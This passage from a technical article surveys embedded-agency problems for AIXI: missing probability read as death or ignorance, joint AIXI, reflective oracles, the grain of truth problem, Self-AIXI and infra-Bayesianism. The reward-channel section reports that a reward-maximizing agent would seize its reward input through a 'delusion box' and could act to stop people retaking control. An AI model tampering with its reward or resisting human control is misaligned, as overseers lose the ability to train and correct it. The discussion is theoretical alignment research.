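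Wyeth considers such situations very rare in practice. He compares them to negotiating with a doctor who is scanning your brain and will treat you only if the scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail too, because they can't control individual neurons. But they can direct their attention, and Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability by treating some of its thoughts as actions it can choose and observe. This would be useful, but adopting it would mean accepting part of the objection, because the designer would have to decide in advance which parts of the computation the agent can see and control.

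Bensinger proposes replacing AIXI's hypotheses with descriptions of whole worlds. Each would come with a bridge hypothesis, a rule for which physical events in that world correspond to the agent's percepts. Such an agent could consider worlds that don't contain it and compare ideas about which object in the world is its own computer. He admits that the proposal is informal and that nobody has shown it leads to better results.

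Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, offers another approach. The agent treats its decision as a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum, and looks for everything that depends on it in each possible world. After the anvil falls, much less in the world depends on the agent's later decisions, so the agent can represent what it would lose. Yudkowsky objected that the theory doesn't explain how to find the objects that carry out the agent's calculation, which is a large part of the original problem.

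### Missing probability as death

AIXI's hypotheses already allow for one kind of ending, since some programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

Here *h* is the history and *a* is the agent's next action. The interpretation is natural because the agent needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

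This kind of death provably has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, because neither a future that doesn't occur nor one with zero reward adds anything to the expected total. An agent can therefore take death into account without having an explicit concept of it.

However, the value of death stays at 0 when the designer changes the other rewards. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 at every step prefers to stay alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent expects −0.5 and prefers to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the behavior of an agent that lives forever. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

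They suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that became capable enough to threaten people would also be capable enough to destroy itself, and the negative rewards would give it an incentive to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that designing a safe way for it to destroy itself would be difficult.

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience, and that experience is misleading. Suppose it gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that in one it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and in the other it can't die. After it has survived 20 steps, the probability of the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%. Only the agent's death could count in favor of the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Under AIXI's usual prior, if it keeps surviving, its estimated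 chance of dying from the actions it actually takes goes to zero, even if the true chance does not.

AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, an AIXI that always takes a harmless action instead of jumping off a cliff gets no evidence about the jump, so it can keep believing that jumping would be fatal. According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive whatever it did.

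This gives AIXI a way to represent its own end, but it doesn't link that end to the anvil. Bensinger argues that AIXI would make the link too late. If AIXI has received percepts at every step so far, a program that keeps producing them is simpler than one with a special rule for stopping. He compares predicting death to predicting that the word "pineapple" will come next in a list of numbers.

His argument is strongest for programs that describe the percepts directly. A program that simulates the room and reads the percepts from a wire may need no special rule, because there is nothing left to read once the anvil cuts the wire. But this again concerns the wire and not the processor. Bensinger also remarks that a program that halts represents the end of everything, whereas people imagining their own death picture a world that carries on without them.

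### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability shows only that some hypotheses make no prediction. In their earlier example, a source gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. On this interpretation, the true probability of a 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing half and judges each policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy. A ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 0 is therefore worth 1/4.

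This calculation is known as the Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it gives AIXI's usual expected reward if the lowest possible reward is 0. In that case the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The two interpretations disagree when the lowest possible reward is not 0.

Their other example shows the difference. In it, action 2 gives a reward 1 higher than action 1 does but may end the interaction. The first row below uses their rewards, and the other rows subtract a constant from both.

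| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2, if missing probability is death | Always action 2, if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −2.00 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

If we interpret missing probability as death, the better policy changes from action 1 to action 2 when the rewards drop by 1. If we interpret it as ignorance, action 2 is better by 0.33 in every row, because the agent assumes it will keep receiving at least the lowest reward. Changing all rewards by the same amount then no longer makes the agent prefer death. But if the interaction really ends in death, the agent in the first row expects rewards it will never receive.

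The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage. For a suitable utility function, a computer can approach the agent's expected utility through estimates that only rise. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst, and they mention rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 as an alternative. Wyeth's 2026 mixture from Case 1 has no missing probability, so an AIXI that used it couldn't represent its own end that way.

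### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

A more direct way to put the agent in the world is to let its hypotheses explain its actions as well as its percepts. Critics had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth looked for a solid proof that it would and could not find one, so he and Hutter studied the question.

Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts:

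$$a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 a_3 e_3 \ldots$$

To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history and uses the universal distribution to predict the next percept. It then plans ahead in the usual way.

Joint AIXI differs from AIXI in that a hypothesis can gain probability by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.9 according to the first and 0.1 according to the second. As soon as the agent pulls left, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the first, before the lever has given any reward. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world, which is characteristic of evidential decision theory.

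Wyeth and Hutter test its predictions in a very simple environment, where actions and percepts are single bits and each percept copies the action just before it. AIXI predicts well here. A short program that describes the copying rule always predicts correctly, so the total probability AIXI assigns to the percepts never falls below that program's starting weight.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn the rule. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that there is a sequence of digits in which every second digit copies the one before, yet Solomonoff's method never becomes reliably certain of the copies. The proof uses this sequence. An adversary can use its odd-numbered digits as the agent's actions. Joint AIXI's errors then add up without limit, so the total probability it gives to the percepts goes to zero. If it gave the correct percept a probability of only 0.9 on 100 occasions, those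 occasions alone would reduce the total to about 1 in 38,000. No computer program can produce the adversary's actions.

A small correction, Solomonoff normalization, repairs this. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities, so that they add up to 1. If joint AIXI gives 0.60 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, with 0.39 missing, normalization raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized version learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary chooses. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1.

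In the copying environment, joint AIXI loses probability but does not assign it to the wrong digit. If we interpreted the missing probability as the chance of death, joint AIXI would keep assigning itself a risk of dying in an environment that only repeats its actions.

Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so possibly none of them describes its choices correctly. But an actual joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the adversary's sequence. Nobody has proved whether the original version succeeds or fails when it acts for itself. The result for the normalized version covers only deterministic environments and gives no bound on how long learning takes. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the problem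 is open. Even perfect predictions about the actions an agent takes wouldn't guarantee that it tries the right ones, as with AIXI's unused lever in Case 4.

Joint AIXI also removes only half of the Cartesian separation. Its hypotheses can include a world in which a crushed computer produces no sensible actions. But when it plans, it still takes the maximum over its future actions, as if it could choose the best one after the anvil falls. To avoid this, an agent has to plan with predictions of its own later behavior, as Self-AIXI does in Case 6.

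### Agents that are only bits in the environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, completely remove the separation between agent and environment. They define a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. The measure combines Legg–Hutter intelligence with the bounded optimality from Case 1. In the most extreme version, the universe is a computation on a tape and the agent is some of the bits on that tape.

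The anvil is now an ordinary event on the tape that overwrites the agent's bits, and an upgrade is an event that overwrites them with better ones. The theory needs no rule for whether missing probability means death, because the universe continues after the agent is gone.

It also gives up much of what made AIXI informative. AIXI has actions, percepts and a policy, so mathematicians can prove that it learns to predict the results of its own behavior. A collection of bits has none of these until someone specifies which changes on the tape count as the agent's actions. The best collection of bits for a given purpose could be a learning program or a simple mechanism that happens to suit the most probable universes. Wyeth argues that once the policy is no longer the main thing to design, it may not make sense to call the result an agent, because the designer is building a tool for a task.

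Wyeth and Hutter accept that the proposal seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be useful. Like bounded optimality, it gives little help in finding the best agent. A useful theory would have to identify what kinds of bits do well in what kinds of universe and explain why.

### The reward channel

AIXI receives its reward through the same boundary as its other percepts, so the hardware that carries the reward is also exposed to the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents modeled on AIXI that can change their own inputs as they like, using a device called a delusion box. They also make the agent's code part of the environment, which can read and rewrite that code.

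Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.5, but the agent can instead use a delusion box to set its reward input to 1 forever. An agent that maximizes reward and understands the box will use it, whatever happens to the rest of the world. According to *Delusion Box*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AIXI before Ring and Orseau. AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and its users could then no longer train it through that channel. If people were likely to take back control, AIXI would also have a reason to stop them.

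The anvil and the delusion box test different abilities. AIXI has no hypothesis in which the anvil changes how it chooses. It can predict the box's effects without such a hypothesis, because the box changes only percepts, which AIXI's programs predict well. AIXI enters the box because it has correctly learned what will happen.

One possible solution is to give the agent a utility function that refers to the world instead of to its percepts. A commenter on Bensinger's essay thought this would also solve the self-knowledge problem, because the agent could find itself in its model of the world. Another commenter didn't know how to begin writing a program that finds a copy of itself in an arbitrary simulated universe, let alone one that judges how good that universe is.

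One commenter on AIXI Labs' 2026 announcement objected that AIXI treats reward as the goal. The commenter wasn't surprised that AIXI-like agents end up manipulating the reward, because nothing in their task requires it to convey what people want. The commenter thought training useful AI is closer to an assistance game, in which a learner tries to work out what a person wants and help them get it.

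A learner of that kind treats reward as evidence. If it set the reward to 1 itself, it would be like an employee forging a letter of praise from an employer. The employee would learn nothing from the letter about what the employer wants. But the learner needs hypotheses about the person behind the signal and about how events in the world produce the signal. These are close to the bridge hypotheses Bensinger asked for.

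The commenter also argued that current training methods are popular partly because they convey developers' wishes fairly well. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then reward it for short tasks through a relatively secure channel. The commenter conceded that these methods may not last, but expected any replacement to spread only if it could also communicate what people want. To connect AIXI to real systems, the commenter wanted to see a series of agents that get steadily better at assistance games until one suddenly stops treating reward as a signal.

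## Case 6: two AIXIs in the same world

Suppose two AIXIs play a game called matching pennies. In each round, each pulls the left or right lever at the same time. The first AIXI gets a reward of 1 if the levers match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. An AIXI that could predict its opponent would win every round, but its opponent is also trying to predict it.

The first AIXI treats the second as part of its environment. AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable environment, so it can learn about any opponent that runs an ordinary program. But AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a second AIXI.

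Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, a condition called realizability. They consider this a weak assumption for AIXI because its class of hypotheses is so large, but it fails when the environment contains a second AIXI.

The condition matters because AIXI's guarantees depend on the weight its prior gives the true environment. If that weight is zero, AIXI loses even the guarantee from Case 4 that it learns to predict the reward from its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that two AIXIs also have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

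This doesn't prove that two AIXIs would play badly. With suitable dogmatic priors (Case 2), each might repeat a simple pattern, and a short program would then explain everything the other sees. But no known theorem covers the general case.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the rules of a repeated game but not each other's policies. Each player starts with a prior over what the others might do, updates it after every round and acts to maximize expected reward. Suppose each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the policies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players then learn to predict each other and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy.

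A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how players can meet the condition. One player's rewards are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A policy may also have no fixed round, in which case it defects only after the other player does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the best response to any beliefs about such opponents is another policy of the same type.

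For example, a player might think that its opponent will either cooperate for as long as the player does or defect from the start. Each round counts for 10% less than the one before.

| First move | Total if the opponent is willing to cooperate | Total if the opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then respond | 30 | 9 |
| Defect, then keep defecting | 13 | 10 |

Cooperating is better if the first possibility has a probability above 1/18, or about 6%. Either way, the player's best plan is among the policies its opponent considers. Two such players will end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

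Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can make a player want to follow a policy that isn't on the list. A player that has defected may now want to cooperate again, in case its opponent responds by cooperating. A policy that does this is neither tit-for-tat nor one of the original policies.

Adding the missing policy to the opponent's list changes the opponent's beliefs and so its best response, which may not be on the first player's list. Adding it there changes the first player's best response in turn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

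Several results suggested that no interesting class could do this. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young made one such argument using the game of matching pennies. Adding a tiny random amount to each reward means the two options almost never have the same expected value. A rational player then has no reason to choose at random and picks the better one. But an opponent that could predict this choice would win every round. So the players either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

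### Reflective oracles

An agent can predict an opponent by running its program. If the opponent does the same, neither program finishes, because each waits for the other's output. A halting oracle doesn't solve this problem, because it determines whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs that use the oracle do.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. These machines can also toss coins. Each question names a machine and a threshold *p*, and asks whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

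- If the probability is above *p*, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

For a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the answer is yes at a threshold of 0.6 and no at 0.8. Another machine can find the probability to any precision by trying thresholds within a narrower and narrower range. It never has to run the first machine, so two machines can predict each other without getting stuck in a loop.

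The third rule prevents a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle may then answer by tossing a fair coin, which makes the machine output 1 half the time.

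The oracle also handles machines that never finish. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.8, but it has some freedom in between. In effect, it divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. Unlike AIXI in Case 5, an agent that uses these completed probabilities has no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance.

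It isn't obvious that one oracle can follow the rules for every machine at once, because changing one answer changes what some machines do, which may make other answers wrong. The existence proof starts with any assignment of answer probabilities, which determines how every machine would behave. That behavior in turn determines which assignments would be correct. A reflective oracle is an assignment that is correct for the behavior it produces.

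A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such assignment exists. The theorem requires each collection to have no gaps, which the third rule ensures by allowing every probability between "always yes" and "always no" at the threshold. In 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

### How the oracle chooses an equilibrium

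An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two levers. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\text{right}) - V(\text{left}) + 1}{2}$$

where *V* is the expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If the right lever is worth 0.7 and the left 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent pulls right. If the levers are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle picks one. The agent therefore doesn't have to detect ties, which was the difficulty with AIXI's exact actions in Case 1.

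In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers also supply the randomness in the players' choices. If the second player pulled the left lever more than half the time, the first would always pull left to match it. The second would then always pull right, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent solution is for both to pull each lever half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

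Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium in a one-round game whose rules and players they know. They also prove that, for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play.

Suppose both players get 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. The rules allow an oracle with which both pull left, another with which both pull right, and a third with which both toss coins and earn only 0.5 on average.

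A single agent can break ties in any way, but with two agents the method matters. If both choose by tossing coins, each expects the same reward from either lever, yet they could double their reward by both choosing the same lever. A full definition of an agent with a reflective oracle must therefore specify which oracle it uses.

Finding an oracle is hard, but easier than it first appeared. The original proof gives no method for constructing one, but Leike and colleagues provide a limit-computable method. It lists all possible questions and starts by assigning rough answers to only a few. It runs the machines for a limited time and checks for contradictions, then adds questions, running time and precision. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries a different answer. Each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, so the method returns to it only finitely often.

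This oracle can't tell which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use it to work out, without any coin tosses, how the oracle would answer a question about that machine, and then do the opposite.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies the idea to prediction and action by replacing the ordinary programs in both theories with machines that can use a reflective oracle.

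The reflective predictor can handle an environment that queries it for the less likely digit and then outputs that digit. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no hypothesis for such an environment. The reflective predictor learns to give each digit a probability of one half, which is correct because the oracle breaks the tie with a coin toss.

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. But reflective AIXI needs a reflective oracle, and the real world contains none, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge. They expect real agents will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict each other, and present reflective AIXI as a step towards a theory of such agents.

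The 2016 paper shows that this class of machines solves the grain of truth problem. The result holds for any prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, including AIXI's usual prior. For each of these priors, some Bayes-optimal policy is itself a machine that uses the oracle, so other agents have a hypothesis that describes it. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is this policy. Reflective AIXI is therefore easier to compute than the known upper bound for AIXI's exact actions, even though it considers more environments.

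The solution also avoids Foster and Young's argument, which requires arbitrary random changes to the rewards. The new class contains only games that a machine with the oracle can compute. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs, because it supplies outputs for machines that never finish. It can therefore make the two levers' expected values exactly equal.

### Learning to play

A grain of truth lets agents predict the percepts their own actions bring, but it doesn't ensure that they play well. Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective AIXIs that play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeatedly pulls left, left, right, while the second always pulls left, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The first could win every round by always pulling left, and the second could win every round by repeatedly pulling right, right, left. Dogmatic priors can keep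 both from ever changing strategy, so they may never reach an equilibrium even though each correctly predicts its own rewards.

A player that knows the rules of matching pennies doesn't have this problem. It can expect to win half the time by tossing a coin that its opponent can't predict, so no threat can hold it to winning only a third of the time.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this case in full in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper had not correctly formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a mixture of all the policies that machines with the oracle can compute, and show that such a machine can also compute the mixture. Players can then use the mixture as their prior over each other's policies, without needing to know that their opponents are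 Bayesian.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What the players know | Their own payoffs; they also see every action | Possibly nothing, not even that other players exist |
| How they act | Bayes-optimal policies | Thompson sampling |
| What happens in the long run | Play resembles that of an approximate Nash equilibrium | Each player is increasingly likely to be following an approximate best response |

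Players in a known game don't have to explore at random. Their play still comes to resemble an equilibrium in which players randomize, as in matching pennies. But they may be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated. Two players might cooperate because each expects the other to punish defection, even if neither would.

The result for unknown games relies on Thompson sampling's random exploration (Case 4), which can reveal that a dogmatic threat is empty but can also lead a player into a real trap. As with asymptotic optimality, players that have ruined their world can still satisfy the guarantee. The proof also requires prior weights that sum to exactly 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute to any precision. AIXI's usual weights sum to less than 1, so they don't qualify.

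### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of assuming that they will be the best possible. It has one mixture over environments, ξ, and another over policies, written ζ (zeta). At each step it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

*Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* after history *h* and then behaves as ζ predicts.

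In the lever example with three steps left, AIXI pulls the right lever, which is worth 1.67 compared with 1.50 for the left. Suppose Self-AIXI is in the same position but expects to pull levers at random after this step. The right lever is then worth only about 1.17, because Self-AIXI doesn't expect to use what it would learn from pulling it. The left is worth 1.33, so Self-AIXI pulls left.

Self-AIXI can improve because its choices become data for ζ. If it keeps choosing the action with the highest predicted value, ζ can come to assign higher probability to such choices. The value predictions then take better follow-up actions into account, which improves the next choice. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing for certain what they will do later. The process also resembles how some game-playing systems search for good moves and then train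 a network to suggest them directly.

Catt and his coauthors argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI. Their argument requires ζ to give some weight to Self-AIXI's actual policy, but they didn't construct a class of policies that contains it. This is a single-agent version of the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues solve it by giving the environments and policies the same reflective oracle. The original argument also needs a technical condition about histories the agent doesn't produce, and nobody has shown that any pair of environment and policy classes satisfies it.

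Kim and Lee instead give Self-AIXI the same kind of random exploration as their own agent in Case 4. They prove, without the unjustified assumptions, that this version comes close to the best achievable reward.

Self-AIXI can learn from its history that its actions tend to get worse after damage, which AIXI's planning doesn't allow for. But Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself remain separate from its beliefs about the environment, so seeing how another copy of its program behaves doesn't directly change what it expects itself to do.

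### Treating one's own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by researchers at Google and their coauthors in November 2025, removes this separation. Its agents have a single mixture over "universes", each of which describes the agent's actions together with everything else. Unlike joint AIXI in Case 5, the framework is designed so that the agent's hypotheses include its own universe.

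Each action an agent takes now counts as evidence about the other agents. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that its opponent will make the same choice:

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$$

$$\text{defect: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$$

The agent cooperates, as it would whenever the chance of a match exceeded two thirds. An ordinary Bayesian agent would defect because it treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own.

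The belief that similar agents act alike can come from a simplicity prior, without being built in by hand. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of the agent takes little more than 1,000 bits, since the description can reuse the program. Describing two unrelated agents of the same size would take about 2,000 bits. A simplicity prior therefore favors universes whose agents resemble each other. The Google paper proves that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

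The paper defines two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the agents' actual similarities. Agents whose hypotheses include the true universe provably approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

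The difference matters because a subjective equilibrium can rest on a mistake. An agent that always defects gets no evidence about whether its twin would have cooperated if it had, just as AIXI in Case 4 learned nothing about the lever it never pulled. The calculation also requires the agent to give every action a nonzero probability. If it were certain that it would defect, it couldn't calculate what it could infer from cooperating.

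Many decision theorists reject this way of reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause its opponent to cooperate. The paper defends it on the grounds that it gives agents new ways to cooperate and that it fits current AI models, which predict what comes after a given text or history. The first reason will persuade only those who already think cooperating with a twin is rational, and the second is about what is convenient to model.

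The paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, to include the true universe among the hypotheses. The inductor is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

### Infra-Bayesianism

All these repairs try to restore realizability by adding hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, instead allows a hypothesis to describe the environment only partially. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no weights on them. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. The true environment only has to belong to the set, so the agent doesn't need an exact description of it.

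In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one hypothesis might be that the opponent cooperates in any round right after the agent cooperates, and may do anything in other rounds. Tit-for-tat fits this hypothesis, and so do some opponents that no program can compute. Under this hypothesis, always cooperating guarantees the agent a payoff of 3 per round after the first. If the agent always defects, the opponent may do the same, leaving the agent with 1 per round.

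A second hypothesis might be that the opponent can do anything. Defecting then guarantees at least 1 per round. A patient agent with both hypotheses can start by cooperating and switch to defecting if its opponent ever defects right after the agent has cooperated. In the long run it averages at least 3 if the first hypothesis is true, and at least 1 otherwise.

The general guarantee has the same form. If the class of hypotheses is learnable, which excludes permanent traps like the one in Case 4, a sufficiently patient agent comes arbitrarily close to the highest reward that a policy can guarantee under any hypothesis containing the true environment. When the agent updates its beliefs, it keeps track of the reward at stake in histories that didn't happen, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

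In matching pennies, an infra-Bayesian agent that knows nothing about its opponent tosses a coin to choose its side. This wins half the rounds on average against any opponent that can't predict the toss, even if that opponent is an AIXI. The agent won't exploit an opponent that usually picks the same side unless one of its hypotheses describes that habit.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure cooperation. Two agents that considered only the second hypothesis would defect forever and each get 1 per round, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

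### What each repair still requires

| Repair | A chosen prior? | Unbounded computation? | A choice of oracle or equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes, though it can be limit-computable | Yes, and all players must share the oracle |
| Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle | Yes, with weights that add up to 1 | Yes, though it can be limit-computable | Yes, and all players must share the oracle |
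| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes, for both environments and policies | Yes | Yes, an oracle for its models of itself and its environment |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Yes, for whole universes | Yes | Yes, an oracle or inductor, and the equilibrium depends on beliefs |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Yes, for the sets but not within them | Not for some small classes of hypotheses | No oracle, but it doesn't select an equilibrium |

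The shared oracle is the hardest of these requirements to justify. Every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable. An agent with one oracle may therefore have no hypothesis that describes an opponent with a different oracle, which brings back the original problem.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see why separate players would have the same oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself. More speculatively, they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A culture can settle some of the same choices as an oracle, such as which side of the road to drive on. Two AIXIs that have never met have no such convention, and AIXI's equation doesn't supply one.
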